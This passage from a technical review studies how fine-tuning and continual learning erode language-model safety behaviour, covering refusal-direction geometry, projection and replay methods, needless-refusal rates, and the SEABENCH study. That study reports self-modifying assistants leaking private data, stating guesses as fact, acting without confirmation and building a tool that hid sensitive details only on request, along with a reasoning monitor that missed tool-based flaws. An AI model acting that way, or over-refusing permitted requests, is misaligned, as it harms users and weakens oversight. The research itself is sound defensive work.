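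Refusal therefore seems to depend on a small subspace of its own and a larger one that it shares with general ability. If a developer protects only the separate subspace, new training can still disturb refusals through the shared one. Protecting both is safer but blocks directions that new tasks are likely to need. Before training, a developer can estimate how much protection will hinder a new task by measuring how much of the task's gradient lies in the protected subspace.

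Some of the apparent overlap may come from imprecise estimates of the refusal direction. Removing the direction found by Arditi and colleagues' method lowers scores on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for a refusal direction with fewer side effects, and removing theirs reduced this loss by 40% on average. Gemma-2-9B scored 61.1 originally, 52.8 with the Arditi direction removed and 56.7 with the Wollschläger direction removed. Better methods might find directions that are more specific to refusal, although some loss remained in all seven models tested.

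Developers might also be able to make safety more separate through training. Yang and colleagues trained models to name any harmful concept in a request before answering, aiming to gather information about harm into a linear subspace. Linear methods then worked better against jailbreaks. Wei and colleagues suggest the opposite goal, because safety that is easy to isolate is also easy for an attacker to remove. A company that keeps its weights private has more to gain from separate safety directions, which could be a weakness in an open model because anyone can edit its weights.

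### Honesty and accepting correction

Nearly all of this evidence is about refusal, which is unusually easy to study. Researchers can compare harmful requests with harmless ones, the first few words of a response usually show whether the model is refusing, and the opening words of refusals vary little. Gradients from different refusals therefore resemble each other.

Honest answers have no such standard opening. A dishonest answer may differ from an honest one by a single number in the middle of a long report, and what counts as honest depends on what the model knows. Accepting correction is even less uniform, since it may involve many actions, such as stopping a task when told to and not undoing the correction afterwards. Examples of either behaviour would probably give more varied gradients, so a protected subspace might need more directions, leaving fewer for learning.

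Earlier work by Rimsky and colleagues, cited by Joad and colleagues, gives some reason for hope because it found linear directions for flattery and for willingness to accept correction. These directions can change a model's behaviour, but that doesn't show they are complete or separate, since the refusal direction can do the same and is neither. The losses on TruthfulQA also suggest that refusal and truthfulness share some directions. Protecting refusal might therefore help preserve truthfulness a little, but it would be unwise to rely on this, because protecting a direction for helpfulness did little to preserve factual accuracy in the experiments by Sun and colleagues.

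A study of honesty could follow the same design as the comparison of 11 kinds of refusal. Researchers could estimate directions from several kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing a source, hiding a failed test and agreeing with a user's mistake. They could then protect the directions from one kind during fine-tuning and measure whether the other kinds became more common. If they did, protecting honesty would require a broader set of examples than protecting refusal does, and perhaps a different method.

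## How an update that starts orthogonal can drift

Suppose a developer has found the directions that refusals depend on, and the gradient of a new task has no component along them. The first small step of training then leaves refusals almost unchanged. But the gradient changes as the weights move, and later steps may have a component along those directions.

In February 2026, Max Springer and colleagues published a theory of how this could happen. They argue that the curvature of the new task's loss bends the path of training into the sensitive directions, and that the damage to safety then grows with the fourth power of training time. They also conclude that projecting updates away from a fixed subspace gives only temporary protection. However, their mathematics describes training without any projection, so it supports a narrower claim than this.

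### Why random updates should be harmless

The theory begins with a reason for optimism. Let F be the Fisher information matrix for a safety behaviour, and move a model's n weights a short distance η in a random direction. The expected safety loss is then about

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta u] \approx \frac{\eta^2}{2n}\,\mathrm{tr}F$$

Here Δu measures how far the model's answers have moved from the safe ones, and tr F is the sum of the sensitivities in every direction. In a model with n weights, a random step has on average 1/n of its squared length along any one direction. If safety depends on 1,000 directions in a model with 7 billion weights, about one part in 7 million of the step's squared length lies along those directions.

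Fine-tuning often does far more damage than this, so the estimate must rest on a false assumption. Max Springer and colleagues blame two assumptions, that updates are random and that F stays the same during training. They cite harmless datasets that weaken refusals within a few steps, large differences between tasks, and Wei and colleagues' finding that refusals depend on about 3% of the weights. These results are good reason to doubt that updates are random, but they are much weaker evidence that F changes, because a gradient that overlapped with the sensitive directions from the start could also produce them.

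### The Alignment Instability Condition

If a new task's gradient initially overlaps with the sensitive directions, movement along them grows in proportion to training time t (the step size multiplied by the number of steps), and safety loss grows with t². A projection can remove this initial overlap, so the theory mainly covers tasks that have almost none.

It treats training as gradient flow, the smooth path that gradient descent approaches as its steps become very small. The weights move with velocity −g, where g is the gradient of the new task's loss. Differentiating again gives the acceleration, ∇g g, where ∇g is the matrix of second derivatives of that loss. The path from the starting weights θ* is therefore

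$$\theta(t)-\theta^* = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,\nabla g\,g + O(t^3)$$

with g and ∇g calculated at θ*. The term in t is a straight line and the term in t² bends it. O(t³) stands for a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as t³.

Let P be the projection onto the d most sensitive directions. The Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

1. Sensitivity is low-rank. Each of the d directions has an eigenvalue of at least λ in F, and all the other eigenvalues add up to no more than a small number ε.
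2. The update starts almost orthogonal, so the length of Pg is at most ε.
3. Curvature couples the new task to safety, so that

$$\|F^{1/2}P\,\nabla g\,g\| \ge \gamma$$

F^{1/2} multiplies movement along each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue. Half the squared length of the result is then the usual estimate of safety loss. When the condition holds, the path satisfies

$$\|F^{1/2}P(\theta(t)-\theta^*)\| \ge \frac{\gamma}{2}t^2 - \sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}\,\varepsilon t - O(t^3)$$

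where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of F. If the first term dominates, safety loss is about γ²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. A developer who tested the model halfway through would see only a sixteenth of the final damage.

Max Springer and colleagues think this explains why refusals seem to fail suddenly. It could explain why a model stays stable for a while and then deteriorates. But they also cite refusals that collapse within the first five steps, and it explains those less well because a fourth-power curve starts out very flat. Overlap from the beginning would fit those cases better.

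### An example with two weights

Let x be a weight that helps with the new task, and let s be the safety-sensitive direction. The fine-tuning loss and the safety loss are

$$L=-x-c\,xs, \qquad L_{\text{safe}}=\tfrac12\lambda s^2$$

Training starts at x = s = 0, where the gradient is (−1, 0), so the first step changes only x. Once x is above zero, raising s also lowers the fine-tuning loss, and the gradient gains a component of −cx along s. Since x grows roughly as t, s grows roughly as ct²/2.

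With λ = 100 and c = 0.2, s is about 0.025 at t = 0.5 and 0.1 at t = 1. Between those times, safety loss increases about sixteenfold, from about 0.03 to 0.5.

The example also shows that the published law, in which safety loss grows in proportion to λγ²t⁴, includes λ twice, because the definition of γ already contains it through F^{1/2}. Here γ is √λ × c = 2, and γ²t⁴/8 gives the correct loss of 0.5 at t = 1. Another factor of λ would make it 50. The proof in the paper's appendix ends with γ²t⁴, without the extra λ. With the correction, the loss still grows as t⁴, but it increases less with sharper safety curvature than the published form implies.

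More importantly, the proof's Fisher estimate of safety loss leaves out terms that grow with the cube of the distance moved. That distance is roughly proportional to t, so the omitted terms can be of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. The proof therefore doesn't establish fourth-power growth in general. The problem doesn't arise in the example because its safety loss is exactly quadratic.

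The result also holds only up to some time t₀ that the theorem doesn't specify, so we can't use it to tell whether a real fine-tuning run is short enough to be covered.

### Removing the sensitive component at every step

In the example, a developer who removes the s component from every gradient keeps s at exactly zero, whatever the step size. This reduces the fine-tuning improvement very little: by t = 1, the loss has fallen by 1.00 instead of 1.03.

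The same is true of any fixed subspace. If no step has a component in the subspace, the sum of the steps has none either. Curvature can turn the gradient towards the subspace, but the projection removes that component before the weights move. The main theorem is about drift into the subspace that was sensitive at the start, and repeated projection prevents that drift.

Max Springer and colleagues cite GuardSpace, Zhang and colleagues' null-space method, as an example of projection, which they call a "snapshot solution" unless the developer keeps updating it. GuardSpace calculates its projector only once but applies it throughout training. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes multiplying every weight update by a projector, built from harmful prompts, while constraining activations. Because such a projector acts on every update, a curved training path doesn't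 weaken its protection of the stored inputs, although it may still fail on requests that weren't stored.

According to a June 2026 abstract by Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), including Max Springer, the condition is sufficient for damage, and static first-order protection "can fail". This is easier to defend than the February paper's description of the damage as "structurally inevitable", since nobody has shown that ordinary fine-tuning tasks usually meet the condition. The abstract appears under the title *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, which seems to belong to a different paper.

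### When the sensitive directions rotate

Repeatedly applying a fixed projection may end up protecting directions that no longer matter most, because F depends on the weights and its main directions can rotate during training.

To see the effect, keep the same fine-tuning loss but change the safety loss to

$$L_{\text{safe}}=\tfrac12\lambda\,(s-0.1x^2)^2$$

As before, safety is initially sensitive only to s. But the safe settings now lie along the curve s = 0.1x², so safety becomes more sensitive to x as training proceeds. By x = 1, the sensitive direction on this curve has turned from (0, 1) to roughly (−0.2, 0.98). A projection that holds s at zero moves the model off the curve. With λ = 100, the safety loss at x = 1 is 0.5, the same as with unprotected training in the original example, and it again grows with the fourth power of x.

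In this example, unprotected training is safer. It moves s to about 0.1t² while x grows as t, so it follows the curve and safety loss stays below 0.0001. This happens even though all three parts of the Alignment Instability Condition hold at the start, so the condition alone doesn't guarantee damage. The appendix to the February paper adds a limit on how much rotation can offset the drift, and this example exceeds it. According to the main text, rotation brings only constant-factor and lower-order corrections, but the correction in the appendix grows with t², as the drift does.

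Re-estimating the sensitive directions repeatedly during the update can limit this drift. In the example, a second estimate at x = 0.5 cuts the final safety loss from 0.5 to 0.125. With n evenly spaced estimates, including the one at the start, the loss is 0.5/n², so ten estimates reduce it to 0.005.

The appendix also contains a useful guide to when a developer should re-estimate:

$$\|P(\theta)-P(\theta^*)\| \le \frac{2L_F}{\Lambda}\,\|\theta-\theta^*\|$$

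The left side measures how far the protected subspace has rotated. L_F limits how quickly F changes as the weights move, and Λ is the gap between the smallest protected eigenvalue and the largest unprotected one. If the gap is small, the subspace may rotate quickly, because a small change in F can swap directions just inside the subspace with directions just outside it. The limit on rotation depends on how far the weights have moved, so a developer could re-estimate the subspace after a set distance instead of a set number of steps.

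Re-estimation doesn't repair earlier damage. If refusals have weakened, the new estimate describes the weakened model, and protecting that estimate may preserve the wrong behaviour. SafeAnchor reduces this risk by merging old and new directions, but Guo and colleagues, who developed it, acknowledge that keeping the merged subspace small may discard some of the old safety directions.

### Seven datasets and an overlap score

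Max Springer and colleagues tested parts of their theory on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. They estimated F for each weight matrix from 100 safe responses, using random projection to compress the gradients. A few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest, as the low-rank part of the condition requires, but some concentration was inevitable with so few examples.

They then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score for each change in weights, d:

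$$\text{overlap score}=d^{\top}Fd$$

This is twice the usual estimate of safety loss, calculated on the compressed weights. They also gave the models 520 harmful requests, and another model rated the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5:

| Training data | Qwen, all weights | Llama, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
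| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| 100 school mathematics problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen to damage safety | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

When the researchers trained all the weights, the overlap score was higher for bad advice and openly harmful answers than for ordinary data. It did not clearly separate the chosen Alpaca examples from harmless data, although those examples did almost as much damage as bad advice. A developer would most need a warning about the Alpaca examples because they look ordinary, while anyone reading the dataset could recognise bad financial advice.

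The score didn't clearly track harm under LoRA. Max Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA adds new dominant directions, making the original F less relevant, or that more of the damage comes from curvature that the score doesn't measure. They also say all the fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two of the Llama results under LoRA were no higher than the original 1.11.

Calculating the score requires the finished change in weights, so a developer can do it before a safety test but not before training. The score also can't confirm the fourth-power law, which would require measuring harm repeatedly during training and estimating γ. The researchers think the curvature calculation takes too much computation, but γ depends only on the vector ∇g g, which a developer can estimate without writing out the whole matrix ∇g. They would calculate g, move the weights a small distance h times g, recalculate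 the gradient on the same examples, and divide the difference by h. In the two-weight example, this gives (0, 0.2), which correctly shows that the path is about to bend towards s. This test looks practical with few protected directions, and it would show how often real tasks meet the curvature part of the condition.

### Flat curvature and rapid collapse

The theory attributes fragile safety to sharp curvature, but Guo and colleagues, who also proposed the routing account, found that safety training flattened safety curvature about a hundredfold in most layers. Flatter curvature would delay the damage but not prevent it. In the original two-weight example, lowering λ from 100 to 1 would cut the safety loss at t = 1 from 0.5 to 0.005, but because the loss grows as the fourth power of t, it would still reach 0.5 by about t = 3.2.

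The safety-trained models still broke down almost at once, which suggests that curvature at the starting point poorly predicted their robustness. An estimate made at the start would also have missed the later sharpening in the last layer.

The low-rank part of the condition has better support. Guo and colleagues estimated a rank of 8 for safety and 11 for science questions, using one standard count of large eigenvalues. In the second-to-last layer, the largest eigenvalue made up 72% of the measured total for safety and 22% for science.

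### How far refusal directions move

Most measurements of rotation concern directions in activations. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked the refusal direction in three models during instruction tuning. The direction drifted in all three, and the largest shift came early, for example within the first pass through the data. A developer who re-estimated the direction only after each task could therefore miss most of the change as it happened.

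The amount of rotation varies widely. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) compared the refusal directions of fine-tuned models with those of the originals. Cosine similarity ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 for versions of a 1-billion-weight Llama model and from 0.71 to 0.98 for versions of a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen model. Rotation was only weakly related to the models' overall decline on four measures, and some models declined even though their refusal direction had hardly moved.

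The original model's refusal direction can also remain useful after fine-tuning. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes a Llama-2-7B chat model fine-tuned on medical data. Fine-tuning can change the layer where researchers find the refusal direction, so the team added the original model's direction at the layer identified in the fine-tuned model. This cut the success rate from 31% to 4% for attacks that add an optimised string of text, and from 18.4% to 10.8% for another set of adversarial requests.

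The angle between two directions is therefore a limited test. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a better one, which finds the refusal direction again at each stage of training and removes it to measure how much refusal still depends on it. *RefusalGuard* also separates two changes that need different remedies: the refusal directions may rotate, or harmful requests may stop activating them. Re-estimating the refusal direction can track its rotation, but won't make harmful requests activate it again.

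None of these studies measured how the Fisher directions in the weights rotate, so they don't show how often a developer would need to re-estimate them. Sun and colleagues, who protect general ability during safety training, refresh their directions at regular intervals. Noise in the gradients and the delay between refreshes both introduce error into their first-order protection. Each refresh requires one extra gradient per protected ability, computed on a small batch of examples, which takes much less compute than a full safety test.

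### Other explanations for the drift

A path can bend because the new task's loss is curved, but the curvature of the old behaviour's loss also matters. Adding it to the gradient-conflict formula gives the approximate change in safety loss from a single step:

$$-\eta\,g_{\text{safe}}\cdot g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g^{\top}Hg$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the safety loss. The second term can be large even if the two gradients don't conflict.

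*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* measured both terms in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The researchers fine-tuned it on narrow data, then resumed training on pretraining data, which gradually erased the new behaviour. The curvature term mattered more when a higher proportion of the fine-tuning examples were narrow, and curvature could erase the behaviour even without gradient conflict. This is good evidence that curvature can cause forgetting, but it doesn't show that the path bends, because both terms describe a straight step.

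In other experiments, overlap appeared immediately. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) proposes that harmless fine-tuning pulls a model back towards behaviour from its longer, earlier training. The researchers used the model's training history to define a "reversion direction" in its activations. The change in activations had a cosine similarity of 0.43 with this direction after one update and 0.65 by step 20. A bending path could explain the increase, but not the initial overlap. Blocking movement along this direction cut harmfulness after 100 steps from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little loss of performance on the new task. Blocking a fixed direction can therefore reduce harm considerably over a short run, though it doesn't eliminate it.

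Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues theorise that the side effects of fine-tuning depend on how much the small weight changes that affect a model's output on the new examples also affect its other behaviour. For a least-squares loss, they prove a lower bound on these side effects. If this kind of overlap causes most safety drift, choosing the right directions for weight changes matters more than controlling curvature.

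Choosing the wrong directions to protect can weaken safety immediately. Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *AsFT*, used an alignment direction like Safe LoRA's and found that moving the model's weights at right angles to it quickly weakened safety. An update can therefore be orthogonal to one safety-related direction and still move along others that refusals depend on.

### Updates that take account of curvature

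Developers can limit the damage by avoiding directions in which the old loss curves sharply. *PLATE* (2026) gives a bound for a well-trained model whose updates stay within an allowed subspace S and move no farther than a distance r:

$$\text{worst-case forgetting} \le \frac{\lambda(S)}{2}\,r^2 + O(r^3)$$

Here λ(S) is the sharpest curvature of the old loss within S. Halving the permitted distance cuts the main term to a quarter. A distance limit would also help with rotation, because the protected directions can turn less over a shorter distance. But a model that receives hundreds of updates would need a limit on its total distance from the tested version, as well as on the length of each update, and the limit on total distance would eventually restrict what it can learn.

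Finding the sharp directions may not require the full Fisher matrix. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) introduces a method that, like OSFT, preserves the strongest singular directions of the pretrained weights. It reports that these overlap substantially with the main Fisher directions, which supports using them as a substitute that needs less compute.

Another approach is to look for flatter solutions during fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues tried adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM), which favours weights where small changes don't greatly increase the training loss. They compared it with ordinary training of all the weights on Alpaca:

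| Model | Extra safety examples | Attack success after 100 examples, ordinary | After 100, ASAM | After 5,000, ordinary | After 5,000, ASAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 75.4% | 63.3% | 71.2% | 68.5% |
| Llama | 10,000 | 59.6% | 42.1% | 67.6% | 49.4% |
| Qwen | None | 63.6% | 32.7% | 57.9% | 60.3% |
| Qwen | 10,000 | 67.5% | 24.5% | 57.6% | 34.2% |

ASAM helped in every case after 100 examples. After 5,000, it still reduced attack success by about 18 to 23 percentage points in the models with extra safety training, but made little difference in those without it. The comparison isn't exact, because Guo and colleagues used a smaller batch size with ASAM. ASAM flattens the loss on the new data, which doesn't necessarily make refusals more stable.

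Some methods may seem to protect a model only because they slow its training. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* reports that, under fixed training conditions, narrow fine-tuning tends to follow a common curve relating progress on the new task to loss of broader ability. Many methods for stabilising training mainly change how quickly a model moves along that curve. A fair test of a curvature-aware method should therefore compare models that have learned the new task equally well, not just models trained for the same number of steps.

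Curvature can also guide repairs after training. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* found that the loss landscape for harmful content kept its geometric structure after fine-tuning, with every fine-tuning method tested. The researchers used this structure to find changes to the model that make harmful answers less likely while preserving performance on the new task. If the structure is as stable as they suggest, rotation may be a smaller problem than it could be in theory. However, the sharpening that Guo and colleagues measured in the last layer shows that some local features of the landscape can change substantially.

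## Replay, removable modules and written memory

In replay, the developer mixes examples of the old behaviour into each new round of training, so the gradient includes the safety loss at the current weights. If one step weakens refusals, later safety examples strengthen them again. Unlike projection, replay doesn't require an estimate of the safety directions.

Other methods leave the main weights unchanged and store what the model learns in a detachable module or in written notes. This makes the learning easier to undo, but the system's behaviour can still worsen in the meantime.

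### Rehearsing refusals or matching old outputs

Safety examples can provide two kinds of training signal. Rehearsal trains the model to reproduce a chosen refusal. Distillation trains it to give each possible next token the same score, or logit, as a frozen copy of the old model. A developer can combine them in one loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta\,L_{\text{refusal}} + \alpha\,\|z - z_{\text{old}}\|^2$$

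Here z stands for the new model's logits on the safety examples, z_old for the old model's, and β and α set the strength of each signal.

Suppose the old model gives "Sorry" a logit of 3 and "Sure" a logit of 1, and no other token matters. It will start with "Sorry" 88% of the time. Distillation stops changing the new model once its logits are back at 3 and 1, so it preserves the old model's faults along with its strengths. Rehearsal keeps pushing the 88% towards 100%, which can make the model refuse more than it did originally, whether or not the request is harmful.

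Alssum and colleagues compared several methods on Llama-2-7B. They first safety-trained the model on 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that looked harmful. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on 5,000 examples, mostly mathematics problems. In some runs, they replaced some of the mathematics problems with harmful questions and compliant answers.

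| Method | Attack success, clean data | Attack success, 10% harmful | Attack success, 30% harmful | Mathematics accuracy, clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 76.7% | 84.8% | 24.8% |
| Distillation on 250 safety examples | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.8% | 22.0% |
| Gradient projection (A-GEM) | 0.9% | 16.6% | Not tested | 22.6% |
| Matching activations on the customer's data | 2.7% | 2.7% | 59.9% | 20.4% |

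A-GEM calculates an average gradient from stored safety examples. If an update would increase the safety loss, A-GEM removes the part of the update along that gradient. On clean data, it worked about as well as distillation and reduced accuracy slightly less. It did much worse when the data contained harmful answers, which Alssum and colleagues attribute to the direct conflict between those answers and the safety training. A-GEM also removes only one averaged direction at a time, so the model may learn to comply with harmful requests through other directions. With elastic weight consolidation, attacks still succeeded 44.8% of the time, even on clean data.

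Matching activations needs no safety examples, because it keeps the model's activations close to the old ones on whatever data the customer supplies. But when the share of harmful data rose from 10% to 20%, attack success rose from 2.7% to 55.6%. Distillation was more robust and needed few safety examples. With 10% harmful data, cutting them from 250 to 50 raised attack success only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

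These conditions favoured replay because the stored examples came from the same dataset as the original safety training. A commercial model's safety training is probably much more varied, so a few hundred examples would represent less of it.

Distillation also left the model refusing 14.4% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. The comparison omits the model's rate before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how many of these refusals were new.

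### Separating the two signals

George Ruellan and Diana Benavides-Prado tested replay and distillation separately in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct first on code, then on German summaries, then on science questions, with 5,000 examples of each. The replay runs added the same 500 examples to every task: 350 harmful requests with refusals, and 150 harmless but suspicious-looking requests with helpful answers.

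The table gives averages over three task orders. Both sets of harmless requests resemble harmful ones, so a model would refuse harmless requests less often in everyday use than in these tests.

| Model | Training | Attack success | Needless refusals, XSTest | Needless refusals, OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| Mistral | No replay | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
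| Mistral | Rehearsal | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| Mistral | Distillation | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| Mistral | Both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama | Before fine-tuning | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| Llama | No replay | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| Llama | Rehearsal | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
| Llama | Distillation | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| Llama | Both | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

Distillation kept each model close to its original behaviour. That was useful for Llama, which already refused most harmful requests, but it left Mistral answering almost half of them. Rehearsal nearly eliminated harmful answers in both models but caused many more needless refusals. Including more harmless examples reduced these refusals. In two Mistral runs that used both distillation and rehearsal, raising the share of harmless examples from 30% to 50% cut needless refusals on OR-Bench-Hard by 11 to 15 percentage points, while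 attack success rose by 1 to 6 points.

Replay had few other drawbacks. It required about 10% more training steps, and Mistral's final coding score was between 53.2 and 54.1 with every method. Complete projection reduced learning more in the SafeAnchor experiments. Replay doesn't block any update directions, so the model can still learn by changing weights that refusals also use.

In those experiments, though, simply mixing in safety examples did much worse on safety than SafeAnchor's full method. The safety score also covered truthfulness and social bias, which examples of refusals may do little to preserve.

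### Refusal without the old refusal direction

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also measured how far each model's refusal direction had turned. In Mistral, the cosine similarity with the original direction was similar without replay (0.74) and after rehearsal (0.72), yet the model without replay answered 69.6% of harmful requests and the rehearsed model answered 1.0%. Distillation barely moved the direction (0.98) but left attack success at 46.7%.

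In Llama, removing the refusal direction after distillation eliminated 71% of refusals. After rehearsal, removing the newly estimated direction eliminated only 6%. The model may have learned to refuse through several directions, or through a different one that the researchers missed because they looked at a single layer. Either way, keeping the original direction unchanged is neither necessary nor sufficient for a low attack success rate.

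The study also applied Safe LoRA, a projection method, to the finished updates from the runs without replay. In Llama, it cut attack success from 38.3% to 20.3% and raised needless refusals on OR-Bench-Hard from 11.1% to 43.7%. Both figures moved back towards those of the original model, so Safe LoRA may simply have undone part of the fine-tuning, although the researchers describe the result as a trade-off.

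In Mistral, Safe LoRA left attack success slightly higher, at 72.4%. A stricter threshold, which projected more of the update, reduced attack success from 77.5% to 50.4% in one task order. The researchers did not tune the threshold for each model or measure task scores after projection, so this is not a full comparison of Safe LoRA and replay. But Alssum and colleagues also found Safe LoRA inconsistent. With 10% harmful data, attack success was 24.4% after training on mathematics and 72.4% after training on film reviews.

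### Behaviour that the examples leave out

Replay protects other behaviour only as far as the examples generalise. Refusals generalise well, and rehearsing 350 of them was enough to change how Mistral answered a separate set of harmful requests. Coverage was still uneven. Llama trained with both signals did better than the original on the main set of harmful requests but slightly worse on another (4.7% against 4.1%).

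Neither replay study included examples of a model admitting that a task had failed or stopping when told to, or tested for these behaviours. Distillation could cover them with less work than rehearsal, because the old model supplies the target outputs, so nobody has to write ideal answers. The developer would still need prompts that bring out the behaviours. If the old model sometimes hid its failures, distillation would preserve that too.

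The examples can also go out of date. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, points out that what developers want from a model changes with regulations, cultural norms and newly discovered failures. Replaying last year's examples would pull the model back towards last year's policy, so the developer has to revise the stored examples whenever the policy changes.

### Repeating character training

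*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* proposes daily character training, a more ambitious form of replay because it would renew a model's values as well as particular responses.

Anthropic introduced character training with Claude 3 to encourage traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online book. *A list of research directions in character training* attributes the first open-source version to Maiya and colleagues (2025). Their method starts with a written constitution that describes the desired character. A stronger model acts as the teacher with the constitution in its context, and direct preference optimisation trains the student model to behave like the teacher without it.

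Nobody appears to have published a test of the daily version. The closest evidence is that a few safety examples can restore refusals after harmless fine-tuning, but we can infer little from this about curiosity or honesty. In the account the book quotes, Anthropic stresses that researchers closely check how each trait changes the model's behaviour, and they could hardly do this thoroughly every day.

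Character training may also become less effective as the weights change. A constitution can guide a model because the model learned in pretraining how people who call themselves honest usually behave. If later learning weakens that association, the same words will have less effect. A developer could instead score the model's answers with a separate, fixed judge, but a model trained against it for long enough may learn to exploit the judge's errors.

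### Modules that can be detached

Konduru approaches the problem from the other end, by making bad learning easy to remove. The method freezes the model's core and puts all new learning in a detachable part, such as a LoRA module. The measure of success is a recoverability factor:

$$R = 1 - \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f_0\,\|\,f_{\text{after}})}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f_0\,\|\,f_{\text{adapted}})}$$

Here f₀ is the original model, f_adapted is the model after new learning, and f_after is the model after an attempt to undo that learning. R is 1 if the attempt fully restores the old outputs and 0 if it achieves nothing.

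Detaching the module from Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights gave an R of 1, to within numerical precision. When Konduru changed the main weights directly, R was 0. This comparison assumes that the developer kept no copy of the original weights. Any careful developer would keep one, and restoring it would also give an R of 1. The practical advantages of a module are that it takes much less storage than a full copy and that a developer can remove one of several modules and keep the others.

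Removing a module is riskier when modules build on one another. Suppose a developer trains module B while module A is attached, then finds a problem in A. Removing A leaves the core model with B, a combination that nobody trained or tested, and B may have learned to rely on A.

A model with a safe core can still be unsafe once a module is attached. Suppose the core gives a harmful request a refusal score of 2, and the model refuses whenever the total score is above zero. If the module adds −3, the total is −1 and the model complies. Detaching the module brings the score back to 2, but it doesn't undo what the model did or erase any notes it wrote while the module was attached. Konduru accepts that the method doesn't guarantee that a module is correct or well aligned while in use, and doesn't protect against a malicious one.

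Freezing the core doesn't remove the need for testing. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a released model is the loss of certification, not the computing time. A model accumulates safety reviews, test reports and outside approvals, all of which refer to one exact set of weights. With a detachable module, these documents remain valid for the core, but they don't cover the combination of core and module that customers use.

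### Safety failures without weight changes

Written memory goes further by keeping every weight fixed. In *Harness Continual Learning* (2026), learning changes only the harness, the software that supplies a model with memory and tools. An optimiser proposes a change, and an evaluator accepts it only if it is valid, helps with current tasks and preserves earlier behaviour.

Written memory makes learning easier to inspect. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that a filter can check what the agent decided to remember as well as what it saw. That would help against an attacker who supplies dangerous material a little at a time, since the pieces would have to come together in notes that a monitor can read. However, easy inspection doesn't prevent safety drift. A protected subspace wouldn't prevent it either, because there is no weight update to project.

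*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of drift in a simulated personal assistant with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, health records and finances. In each of 48 sequences, the assistant first did five ordinary tasks and could learn from feedback. Depending on the sequence, it could rewrite its operating rules, its memory or its tools. The researchers then switched learning off and gave it five tasks that tested safety. For comparison, they gave the same five tasks to an identical assistant that had not learned anything.

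With three recent models (Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna), learning raised the share of test tasks completed from 35.7% to 47.2%. The assistants that had learned also failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while those that had not learned failed none. Some disclosed private information, and others stated guesses as facts or acted without asking for confirmation.

The zero comes from how the researchers chose the tests. Their software rewrote each task up to five times, looking for a version that the learning assistant failed and the other one passed. Across all 3,435 versions tried, the learning assistants failed 1,105 (32%) and the others 833 (24%). By this fairer comparison, learning still made failures about a third more common. The search was designed to find failures, so 32% isn't an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use.

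Assistants that could rewrite their tools failed most often, on 56% of the selected tests, compared with 39% for those that could rewrite their operating rules and 37% for those that could rewrite their memory. In one case, an assistant wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only when asked to, instead of by default. Rules tended to fail because an instruction to "always" do something overrode an earlier safety rule. Memories tended to fail because the assistant kept a fact but lost the context in which it applied.

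Das and colleagues also built a monitor that read Kimi's reasoning before Kimi answered. The monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures due to rules or memory but only 55% of those due to tools, because the reasoning could look harmless when the flaw was in the tool's code. A developer would need to review the tools as well as the agent's reasoning.

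People can delete a bad rule once they find it, but the study didn't test whether this restores safe behaviour. It compared assistants that had learned with ones that hadn't, so its results link the failures to the learning process as a whole. To show that one note or tool was responsible, the researchers would have to remove only that item and repeat the test.

### Whether written notes are enough

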